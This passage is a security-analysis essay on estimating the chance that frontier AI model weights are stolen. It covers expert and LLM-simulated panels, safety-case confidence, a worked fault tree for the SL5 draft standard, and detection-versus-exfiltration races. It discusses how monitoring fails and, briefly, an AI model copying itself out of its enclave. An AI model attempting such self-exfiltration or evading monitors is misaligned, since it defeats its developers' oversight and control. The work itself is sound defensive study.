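The probability of success is still relevant, but estimating it requires new questions, because SaferAI's figures are averages over many organisations and its models keep defences constant while AI improves. To estimate what a control contributes, the analyst would have to describe the weight store in detail and ask for the probability with and without that control, against the same attacker with the same AI system. Multiplying the developer's own estimate by SaferAI's increase would not work, because the result can exceed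 1. For example, an increase from 0.02 to 0.03 is a factor of 1.5, which would turn a probability of 0.8 into 1.2.

The structure would also have to change. SaferAI decided against attack trees partly because no single network can represent thousands of different victims. That reason doesn't apply when there is only one network to protect. Its models also assume that an attack must succeed at every step in a single chain of tactics, so a control that halves the chance of success at any one step halves the chance of the whole attack succeeding. Attackers targeting real model weights might switch to another route, such as an employee with access, and the control would then reduce the overall chance by less than half.

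### Language models as panellists

A human panel for each scenario would have been slow and expensive, so SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight. It gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, each with the background of a particular kind of security specialist, and asked for the same estimates. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with the human panel on the ransomware scenario. The two groups' probabilities differed by 6 percent on average and never by more than 15 percent, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The equation multiplies its three quantities, so if all three were 70 percent too low, the estimated damage would be 0.3³ = 0.027 of the correct value, or about one thirty-seventh. In the full model, the human panel's estimate of the increase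 in damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI system, which is inconsistent when that system can do everything the weaker one can.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea more thoroughly. (Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's report on the nine models.) In their version of the Delphi method, language models play both the panellists and the organiser. The true probability that an attack will succeed is unknown, so they tested the panels on benchmark scores, which can be checked. They hid one AI system's score on a benchmark, showed a panel the other systems' scores and asked it to predict the missing one.

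On three security benchmarks, predictions from panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. Their average error was also small, at 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always predicting the average of the other scores. The error matters because predictions that were always twice the truth would still have a correlation of 1. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the correlation became negative on two of the benchmarks, so the panels had evidently been using knowledge about the systems and not just patterns in the numbers.

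The panels did less well at expressing uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. This is a serious limitation when estimating the probability of theft, because the upper end of the range may matter more than the best guess. On one benchmark, the largest error occurred when the hidden system was better than any the panel had seen. An analyst asking about a state's best operation, or about next year's AI, has to extrapolate in the same way.

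The personas added little variety. Answers from different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after the personas received a summary of one another's answers. Answers from the same persona on different language models still differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert who answers five times than to a panel of five. Running the panel on several language models would add more variety, although models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

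### Why agreement with experts is not accuracy

Lorenz and Fritz also gave simulated panels the five questions from SaferAI's pilot. GPT-5.1's answers differed from group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1's answers must therefore have differed from group B's by at least 11.6 points on average. Nobody knows which group was right, so these comparisons can't show whether GPT-5.1 did well. Language models may also have been trained on the same reports that human experts read, and both may have picked up the same errors from them.

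Human answers helped to uncover an ambiguity in the briefing for SaferAI's ransomware scenario, where the simulated experts put the typical ransom payment even below its value without AI. Lorenz and Fritz read the panellists' reasoning and traced the problem to two figures in the briefing, a 30 percent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most simulated panellists had multiplied the two, giving $165,000 per victim, but the question concerned only victims who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6 percent of the human median.

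Researchers could usefully read the simulated experts' reasoning and repeat the exercise immediately, which is seldom possible with a human panel. But the difference between the human and simulated answers had drawn attention to the question, and an analyst with no human panel might have missed it. Also, if researchers reword only the questions on which the two panels disagree, agreement will rise even if both panels are wrong about the rest.

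A third comparison covered sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. For 2050 under strong warming, the simulated panels' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. Across the studies, simulated and human panels agreed best near known starting values and diverged on open-ended counts and distant extrapolations. Simulated experts may therefore be most useful for producing a first draft of a fault tree, which analysts can use to decide where they most need scarce human specialists.

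### Many small estimates or one direct one

Some researchers doubt that breaking the problem into parts improves the answer. They would instead show experts the AI system, with everything known about it, and ask how much damage it will cause. Nuclear engineers could rely on failure records for valves and pumps, but security experts have no such records for each tactic, so the parts may be as hard to judge as the whole.

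The critics mainly worry that the equation leaves out how people react to changes in profits and losses. Criminals will attack more if attacks become more profitable, and if losses grow, companies will improve their defences and governments may step in. Experts can allow for these reactions when they estimate the total, but not when they estimate one tactic at a time. The critics also distrust the easy agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and a model chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement.

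Defenders of the detailed models reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that broad ones lead them to imagine different scenarios without noticing. They cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which people estimated more accurately when they broke a question into parts. A single overall estimate also doesn't show which step to defend. But they concede that the gain in accuracy may be lost when the model multiplies the estimates for the parts, and they would like to collect and compare both kinds of estimate.

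The outcome depends on how errors combine. Suppose a model multiplies ten estimates, each typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, many cancel out, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of

2^√10 ≈ 9.

The detailed model is then better only if a direct estimate would be wrong by more than a factor of nine. If all ten errors are in the same direction because the experts share a mistaken view of attackers, the product is wrong by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. No one has yet measured which case is closer to the truth for AI-assisted attacks.

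An analyst can ask experts for the overall probability of weight theft first, then for the probability of each step. If they put the overall probability at 5 percent per campaign but their answers for the steps multiply to 0.01 percent, either the attack tree is missing a route or the experts have misjudged something. It is worth finding out which before using either figure.

### Confidence in a safety case

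A developer may also have to convince others that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument for that conclusion. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The arithmetic is similar to that of a risk model, although a risk model follows the order of events in an attack and a safety case follows the order of the argument.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument about AI and cyberattacks. The claim was that if criminals used an AI system for a new type of attack, the developer would notice and take the system offline within seven days. It depended on three smaller claims, to which the researchers gave illustrative probabilities:

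| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 0.6 |
| The developer updates its safety case within five more days | 0.9 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day after that | 0.8 |

If the claims are independent, the confidence that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7) and subtract the total from 1, which leaves 0.3. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of this method too, but the result is a lower limit whether or not the claims are independent. The upper limit is 0.6, because the argument can't be more certain than its weakest necessary claim. The confidence would approach that limit if the claims tended to be true or false together, perhaps because the same team is responsible for all three tasks.

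The full fragment contained four more claims, which justified the steps of the argument. With those included, overall confidence was 0.2 by multiplication and zero by the sum of doubts. For 95 percent confidence in the whole fragment, each of its seven components would need about 99.3 percent, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. In an argument with 50 components, each would need 99.9 percent.

Very few statements about how a company will behave in an emergency deserve such confidence. To assess claims and doubts of this kind, Barrett and colleagues tried their own panel of simulated experts, based on the small language model GPT-4o-mini. They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. On these questions, it was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. They then asked the panel how likely each of eight objections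 to the safety case was to be valid. Seven of the eight estimates were between 62 and 73 percent. The estimates had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points over ten repetitions, which shows that the procedure is repeatable but doesn't establish that its estimates are accurate.

Both ways of combining confidence also penalise thoroughness. A developer who states an assumption adds a claim that carries some doubt, so the total is lower than if the assumption had been left unstated. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but that brings back the subjectivity the calculation was supposed to reduce. A second, independent line of evidence is a better remedy. If either of two independent arguments is enough to establish a claim and each has a 0.8 chance of being sound, confidence in the claim rises to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

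Confidence in a claim about theft is different from the probability of theft. A developer might be 95 percent confident in an argument that a campaign has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. That leaves a 5 percent chance that the argument is wrong, in which case it sets no limit on the probability of theft. According to Barrett and colleagues, the creators of Assurance 2.0 recommend such numbers mainly for less critical systems.

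## A worked fault tree for a high-security store of model weights

An analyst needs a detailed description of a particular store's defences to estimate the risk to its weights, but developers have good reason to keep such descriptions secret. However, in March 2026 a group of security specialists published a draft standard for a store that might withstand OC5, the strongest of RAND's five classes of attacker. The standard's requirements are specific enough to build a fault tree from.

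### The SL5 draft standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose contributors include security staff from AI developers, former government officials and data-centre operators. The task force wants American developers to have the option of reaching RAND's fifth security level by 2028 or 2029. A web copy of the draft, hosted outside the task force's site, is marked as last updated on 4 June 2026, but it is still numbered version 0.1 and has no explanation of what changed.

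*The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most of these developers were between SL2 and SL3, but that estimate is now more than a year old. SL3 is much quicker to reach than SL5. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls that a developer could introduce step by step within 6 to 12 months. The SL5 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chips, and developers are expected to need many other controls as well.

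Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a developer would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept cutting the model off from the internet. The draft also covers sabotage and the theft of research secrets, both of which the tree below leaves out.

The developer's high-security network has no connection to any outside network. It contains weight enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines that hold the weights and do all the work that needs direct access to them, such as training and running the model. Each enclave stays in a single facility. Only programs that the developer has tested and digitally signed may run in an enclave. Human and AI researchers try out new code elsewhere on the network.

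Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues intend this limit to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". This works only if the weights are much larger than the results researchers need to take out, and the draft doesn't yet set a figure. Larger amounts of data have to leave on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

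The draft also requires two-person integrity: two authorised people must be present at all times in the areas that house the network. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and one of them must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. To protect its supply chain, the developer assesses its suppliers, inspects critical hardware and tests a sample of its AI accelerators (the chips that run the model) before accepting them. On encrypted links between sites, it installs two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, so that one supplier's mistake doesn't expose the traffic.

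None of these requirements comes with a probability of failure.

### Three paths to theft

The tree's top event is that a complete, usable copy of the weights leaves the developer's control during one OC5 campaign. Three paths lead to it, and each requires two barriers to fail. All the probabilities are invented.

| Path | First barrier fails | Second barrier fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
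| Network | Attackers gain control of a machine in the enclave (0.10) | They copy the weights out before monitoring catches them (0.05) | 0.005 |
| Insider | Somebody with access to the weights helps the attackers (0.10) | The second person and the monitoring of staff don't stop it (0.10) | 0.010 |
| Hardware | Tampered equipment gets past the supply-chain checks (0.05) | Monitoring misses what the equipment does in the enclave (0.10) | 0.005 |

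The second probability on each path assumes that the first barrier has already failed. Multiplying along the paths and joining them with an OR gate gives

1 − 0.995 × 0.990 × 0.995 ≈ 0.020.

Attackers therefore steal the weights in about one campaign in 50, and half of the risk comes from the insider path. Attackers who can try only one path will choose the insider path, and their chance of success falls to 0.010.

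The 0.10 probability of a helpful insider roughly follows from Dean's rate for spies and coerced staff. If 20 people have access to the weights and each has a 0.5 percent chance of working for the attackers, the chance that at least one does is 0.095. Cutting the group to ten would roughly halve that chance. The second probability is harder to justify. A second person drawn from the same group would have far less than a 0.10 chance of also working for the attackers, but might be careless or believe a colleague's false explanation.

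A developer can lower this risk by changing who works with whom, though the effect isn't simple. The American government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. Rotation gives a dishonest employee less time to win over a particular partner. Against a state that recruits people separately, it may do harm. Suppose the attackers have already recruited two of ten employees. If the pairs are random and permanent, the two are partners with probability 1/9, or 11 percent. If the developer draws new pairs every month, the chance that they work together at some point in a year is

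1 − (8/9)¹² ≈ 0.76.

Two-person integrity therefore gives less protection in a long campaign than in a single attempt, and OC5 campaigns last for years.

### Changing the tree

The result of 0.020 depends on the six inputs, how the barriers fail together, and whether the list of paths is complete. The table shows how much it changes under different assumptions about these.

| Change to the tree | Probability of theft |
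|---|---|
| No change | 0.020 |
| Either insider probability is half as large | 0.015 |
| Any one network or hardware probability is half as large | 0.017 |
| Monitoring fails on all paths at once, with probability 0.03 | 0.026 |
| Monitoring fails on all paths at once, with probability 0.2 | 0.062 |
| There is a fourth path, with probability 0.05 | 0.069 |
| The store faces nine independent campaigns | 0.17 |
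| All six probabilities are three times as large | 0.17 |
| All six probabilities are a third as large | 0.002 |

The shared monitoring failure matters because every second barrier depends on monitoring. If one team handles all the alarms, or one program collects all the logs, a single failure could disable the second barrier on every path. A theft would then need only one of the first barriers to fail, which happens with probability 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.23. If the shared failure has a probability of 0.03, in addition to the failures already in the tree, the total becomes

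0.97 × 0.020 + 0.03 × 0.23 ≈ 0.026.

Attackers will target such a weakness. If they raise the probability of this failure to 0.2, theft becomes three times as likely as in the original tree.

The analyst has to find out whether the experts already included this failure in their estimates for the second barriers. If the 0.05 and 0.10 in the tree already include the 0.03, adding it again counts it twice. The correct total is then about 0.019, slightly lower than before, because the second barriers on different paths tend to fail in the same campaigns. A cause that defeats both barriers on one path is worse. If a tenth of each insider probability comes from such a cause, such as a manager who can both grant access and waive the two-person rule, the insider path's probability rises from 0.010 to 0.018 and the total rises to 0.028.

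The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires protection against shared failures in the encryption devices between sites, but not in monitoring. A second, independent monitoring system would help. If each system fails with probability 0.2, both fail with probability 0.04, and the total drops from 0.062 to 0.028. However, a second system also adds equipment to configure and protect. In her talk, Thiergart argued that complexity gives attackers more to attack, and that developers would have to simplify their systems radically to reach SL5.

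The missing path has an even larger effect. If its probability is 0.05, it is two and a half times as likely to lead to theft as the other three paths combined, and work on those three would lower the total probability of theft only slightly. Halving one of the insider probabilities, for example, would lower it from 0.069 to 0.064.

At least three kinds of attack are candidates for a fourth path. The draft's threat model includes attackers who pick up signals that equipment gives off, but the tree has no branch for them. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded rooms and racks, but they haven't settled how strong the shielding must be. Attackers might also plant harmful content in the data that the developer brings in from outside. The draft requires developers to isolate and screen such data, though Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening isn't good enough against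 sophisticated adversaries. The third candidate is an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a kind of insider threat, but leave measures aimed specifically at it to later versions of the draft.

An analyst could add a branch for each of these and another labelled "other", whose probability experts would estimate. That estimate will be poor, but leaving the branch out amounts to setting its probability to zero.

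The nine campaigns might come from three states that each try three times. The figure of 0.17 assumes that these campaigns share no weakness and that nobody learns from earlier attempts.

### Errors in the inputs

Suppose each input is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. This is modest by the standards of the reactor studies. Each path multiplies two inputs, so with independent errors it is typically wrong by a factor of

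3^√2 ≈ 4.7.

With shared errors, the factor is 3 × 3 = 9.

The three paths behave differently because the tree adds them. When their errors are independent, an overestimate on one can offset an underestimate on another, so the total is usually more accurate than the estimate for a single path. Shared errors don't cancel in either a sum or a product. If the tree estimates a 2 percent chance of theft per campaign, the true chance is 17 percent (about one campaign in six) when all six inputs are too low by a factor of three, and 0.2 percent (about one in 450) when they are all too high by the same factor.

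The ranking is less sensitive to input errors. If every input is wrong by the same factor, the insider path still contributes about half of the risk. It stops being the largest contributor only if the errors differ between inputs, for example if the insider inputs are each too high by a factor of two and the others are right.

### A race between copying and detection

The tree treats copying the weights over the network as one event with a probability of 0.05. That hides the effect of the outbound limit, which works by making the theft take longer. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, treat such a theft as a race. The thief already controls a server with the weights on it and sends them out gradually. Every day the defender has the same probability p of detecting the thief, and the theft fails if detection comes before the last of the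 data has left. If copying takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^T.

The table applies this to one terabyte of weights, with invented limits and detection probabilities. (A limit of 10 GB a day is slightly less than 1 megabit per second.)

| Daily limit | Days needed | Daily probability of detection | Probability that the copying succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 100 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
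| 1 GB | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.000000002 |
| 1 GB | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.14 |

Reducing the limit to a tenth of its value seems to reduce a serious risk to about 2 in a billion. The last row shows how much this depends on p. When p is small, (1 − p)^T is close to exp(−pT), so only the product of p and T matters. That product is 2 in both the first and third rows, so their results are nearly the same.

Whether p falls with the limit depends on how the defender detects thieves. If an audit or an alarm is likely to reveal an intruder's presence on the server, each extra day adds risk for the thief, and p may stay at 0.02. If the defender mainly looks for unusual amounts of outgoing data, a thief who sends a tenth as much each day may be only a tenth as likely to be detected on any given day. In that case, the lower limit gains the defender nothing. Brown and colleagues assumed a fixed p for simplicity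 and did not measure it.

The formula also assumes that the chance of detection each day is independent of what happened on earlier days. But a flaw that hides the thief on the first day will probably still hide the thief on the thousandth. If there is a 0.03 chance that such a flaw defeats monitoring throughout the campaign, the probability of success in the second row rises from 2 in a billion to 0.03. The reactor analysts had the same problem with dependent failures among control rods.

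The copying time matters as much as p. Because T is an exponent, halving the 100 days in the first row would raise the thief's chance from 0.13 to 0.36. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could compress weights much further than developers normally do, so a developer should base the limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful.

A strict enough limit could work without any detection. At 0.1 GB a day, copying a terabyte would take 27 years, by which time the model would be worthless. This is closer to what Thiergart and colleagues intend, and it removes the need to estimate p. However, the limit would also restrict researchers. If 100 of them shared the enclave, each could take out about 1 MB a day, which is plenty for text but very little for other data. The draft suggests processing results inside the enclave and sending out only the necessary information, such as a model's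 answer without the reasoning that led to it.

Even a perfect limit on the network blocks only one path to theft. With the first row's 0.13 in place of the original 0.05, the tree gives a theft probability of 0.028. With the second row's 2 in a billion, it gives 0.015, because the insider and hardware paths remain. A strict limit could also make insider theft more likely, because legitimate transfers too large for the network have to leave on physical media, so more people will handle copies of the weights.

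Brown and colleagues also tested hidden marks that identify the owner of the weights. They considered these cheap and effective, but the marks only help to establish where a stolen copy came from, after the tree's top event has occurred.

### What a developer can test

A developer can test some of the inputs directly instead of relying on experts, though others are much harder to test. It can try to push data out of an enclave at full speed and measure how much gets through, or try to run an unsigned program and check whether the machine blocks it. The draft requires regular tests of whether data can leave, but lets each organisation decide how often to run them.

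| Probability in the tree | What tests can show | What experts still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers control a machine in the enclave (0.10) | Whether skilled testers can break in | Whether a state knows methods that the testers don't |
| They copy the weights out (0.05) | The real data limit, and how often monitoring catches test transfers | How much better a state would hide the transfer |
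| Somebody with access helps them (0.10) | Very little | Nearly everything |
| The second person doesn't stop it (0.10) | How staff react when a colleague breaks the rules in a drill | How they would react to bribes or threats |
| Tampered equipment gets in (0.05) | Whether inspectors find equipment that testers have altered | How well a state would hide its changes |
| Monitoring misses the equipment (0.10) | Whether harmless test devices set off an alarm | How quietly a state's device would operate |

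Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Priorities* that developers can generally hire red teams to imitate OC3 and some OC4 attackers, although often at a high price. No commercial service can fully simulate an OC5 attacker, so a red team's failure to break into the enclave is little evidence that a leading state would fail too.

They propose that the developer give the testers what a state would probably obtain, such as an employee's credentials, physical access, full knowledge of the system, or the kind of network foothold that an unknown software flaw would provide. The testers would then start behind the tree's first barrier and measure the second. This matches the second column of probabilities, which assume that the first barrier has failed.

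Without such tests, the theft probability ranged from 0.002 to 0.17. If the tests established the three second-barrier probabilities exactly, but the experts' estimates for the first barriers could still all be wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the range would narrow to between 0.007 and 0.059. Real tests would narrow it less, because the testers may be easier to catch than the people they imitate.

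Gekker and colleagues also recommend that governments run some of the tests, using what their intelligence services know about other states' methods. Three of the authors would profit from more testing because they work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers, and two of the three own shares in it. They disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias in the recommendations.

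Tests of hardware have a weakness of their own. The draft asks developers to take a sample of accelerators and check that their security features work. Suppose a state has altered ten chips in a delivery of 10,000, and the developer tests 300. The chance that at least one altered chip is in the sample is about

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26.

The altered chips may pass the test anyway, since a hidden addition can leave all the security features working normally. Sampling is also a poor way to find a few tampered chips, though it works well for discovering that a whole product line lacks a feature. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a back door installed during manufacture could bypass every other security mechanism. If so, the hardware path requires one failure instead of two, and its probability rises from 0.005 to as much as 0.05.

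For the insider path, the developer can check employees' finances and interview their references, but it can't stage a realistic attempt by a foreign state to recruit them. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough for SL5 without government help. The input that accounts for the largest part of the tree's risk therefore has the least evidence behind it.

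### What secure hardware would change

Stored weights can stay encrypted, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting them only in an isolated part of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read. The processor can also prove which program it is running (attestation). The main cloud providers already offer such systems. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked using confidential computing for AI as the fourth-highest priority in AI security.

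Present systems leave gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and commercial products don't claim to withstand physical attacks. Gekker and colleagues point out that even the most advanced systems consist of dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if attackers compromised it. That is an OR gate with many inputs. With 30 components and an invented probability of 0.002 for each, the chance that at least one fails is

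1 − 0.998³⁰ ≈ 0.06.

A September 2026 proposal would extend this kind of protection to weights that a developer hands over to a customer. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the company OPAQUE would keep the weights encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets agreed conditions and a separate service releases the key. OPAQUE reports that it has run the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. Anyone can run the 91 public checks, but they use synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips, and they skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. Passing all 91 shows that the program follows its own rules, but provides no estimate of how often the hardware would fail.

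Pogorelec also notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether it came from an approved chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. An analyst would have to add the theft of that key to the tree as a basic event. Stealing the key could defeat the protection without setting off an alarm, because the attacker's proof would pass the service's check.

Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious device, the secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, and it would run no operating system or other general-purpose software. The rest of the computer could send it questions and receive answers, but would have no command for reading the weights. Because the module would have so few functions, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of its design are secure, which is impractical for an ordinary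 accelerator.

The module would add a third barrier to the network and insider paths in the tree, because attackers who controlled a machine or had an employee's help would still need to open the module to get a readable copy. If they had a 0.1 chance of opening it (an invented figure), the combined probability of those two paths would fall from about 0.015 to 0.0015. The hardware path would stay at 0.005, since attackers could tamper with the module before it reached the developer. The total would drop from 0.020 to 0.0065, and the hardware path would account for more than three-quarters of it. The developer would depend less on its own staff and more on whoever designs and builds the module.

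The estimate also depends on every module having the same design. A design weakness in one module would be present in all of them, and a developer that had bought thousands couldn't replace them quickly. Gekker and colleagues want engineers to be able to update the modules securely, but an update channel would give attackers another possible route and would need its own branch in the tree.

No such module exists yet. Gekker and colleagues think a complete one is probably several years from production. They cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states alone would take 18 months to four years. Thiergart and colleagues add that developers must approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed, because nobody can add these features afterwards. A developer that wants secure hardware by 2028 or 2029 would therefore have to commit to it before anyone can test whether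 it works.

The module would also do little to stop an adversary from copying some of a model's abilities by putting many questions to it and training another model on the answers. Gekker and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem for many uses of AI. The tree doesn't count it, because its top event requires a copy of the weights themselves. If the developer's main concern is that a rival state obtains an equally capable model, the tree needs a broader top event and another path to cover such copying.

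## How much evidence a low theft probability needs

An analyst can also check a calculated theft probability against the number of known thefts. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, found no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. But a few years could pass without a theft even if the probability were fairly high.

### Theft, leak and unauthorised use

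RAND's count of one or two leaks of leading models doesn't contradict this finding. A leak, unlike a theft, starts with someone who was allowed to have the weights. Meta had sent its 2023 model to approved researchers, and Mistral had given its model to an early customer, before copies spread online. The leaks therefore show little about how well either company protected its own servers.

Outsiders can also use a model without permission and without stealing its weights. In April 2026, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic found no evidence that the intrusion had affected its core systems. Criminals also do this on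 a large scale through LLMjacking, which means using a victim's account or server to run models at the victim's expense. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that LLMjacking has cost some organisations up to $1 million. Unlike a thief with a copy of the weights, these users can no longer use the model once the owner cuts off their access.

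The 2026 case closest to a theft of weights happened at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Intruders used its internal credentials in early October and reached its development machines through a cloud provider on 24 October. The company confirmed that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The models belonged to customers, and the company hasn't said publicly whether the intruders took working copies. The case therefore doesn't count as theft in the worked tree, which requires a complete, usable copy.

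The timing of detection and disclosure matters when counting such cases. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that Fireworks said in its first notice in October that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. The company mentioned the incomplete weights only in its update a month later. It had noticed the intrusion almost at once, and the intruders were criminals who ran their own jobs on its machines. A spy who copied the files and left might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

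None of the other prominent incidents of 2026 was a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes the company's chief executive as writing that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

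### What a record without thefts proves

Suppose developers have guarded valuable weights for a total of 30 developer-years (six developers for five years each, for example) and nobody knows of a theft. If thefts happen at a constant rate of λ per developer-year, the chance of seeing none in T developer-years is

P(no thefts) = exp(−λT).

A common way to summarise such a record is the 95 percent upper bound, the rate at which there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing no thefts. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives

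λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

If no thefts occur in 30 developer-years, the 95 percent upper bound is 0.10 thefts per developer-year, or a yearly probability of about 10 percent. If every developer faced that probability, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no thefts over the whole period.

If only half of all thefts become known, the bound on the rate doubles to 0.20, which corresponds to a yearly theft probability of 18 percent. The table shows the bound for longer records and for thefts that are harder to discover.

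| Developer-years with no known theft | All thefts become known | Half do | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 18% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Ten developers would need to go 300 years without a theft to show from the record alone that a developer's yearly probability of theft is at most 0.1 percent, and every theft would have to be discoverable. Nobody knows what share of thefts becomes known, and for thefts by the strongest states it could well be less than one in ten.

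Counting the leaks raises the upper bound to 15 percent with one event in 30 developer-years, and to 19 percent with two. An analyst estimating the chance that a model gets out by any route should include them, but one estimating how well a developer's own servers are protected should probably leave them out.

The record is even weaker evidence about the controls than about the yearly risk. If a leading state launches a top-priority campaign against a given developer once in ten years (an invented rate), 30 developer-years contain about three campaigns. Three failures out of three would leave an upper bound of

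1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63 percent

on the chance that such a campaign succeeds. The rate of attempts has probably also risen as models have become more valuable, so the early years deserve less weight than the recent ones. A simple count gives them the same weight.

### The limits that software engineers found in 1993

Engineers certifying airliner flight controls faced a harder version of this problem. Their usual target was at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who starts with no strong opinion and sees a system run for some period without failing should give it only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. By that reasoning, five years without a theft justify only about a 50% chance of no theft in the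 next five.

A recent example shows how this works for separate demands on a system, such as each time a safety program has to shut down a machine. If every failure probability is equally likely beforehand, and the software has handled n demands without failing, the chance that it also handles the next m is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

A failure-free record supports a low failure probability only over far fewer demands than the record contains. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) considers a system that has handled 4,602 demands without a failure. Its chance of failing at least once is 1 percent over the next 46 demands, 10 percent over the next 500 and 18 percent over the next 1,000.

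Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including good development practice, experience with similar products and mathematical proof. All of it could support moderate claims, but they found no way to combine it to justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, argues that engineers cannot show that a system meets the target by combining several less reliable parts. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, that happens once in ten billion hours. If one failure in a thousand affects both programs, it happens once in a hundred million hours, which is a hundred times as often. Engineers can test each program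 for a few hundred thousand hours, but to rule out shared failures they would have to test the pair for hundreds of millions. When they assume independence, they are using the assumption in place of evidence that nobody can collect. The same applies to layered controls around model weights.

A yearly theft probability of 0.1 percent corresponds to about one theft in nine million hours, which is roughly a hundred times less demanding than the airliner target. But airlines can combine the hours from thousands of aircraft that run the same software, whereas few sites store frontier weights, and those sites differ from each other and change every year.

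### What an expert's confidence supports

Because the record is so short, most of the support for a low estimate has to come from experts. An expert who examines a store might be 90 percent sure that a campaign has at most a 0.001 chance of success. A decision maker could easily treat this as an estimate of about 0.001, but it doesn't include how likely the campaign is to succeed if the expert is wrong.

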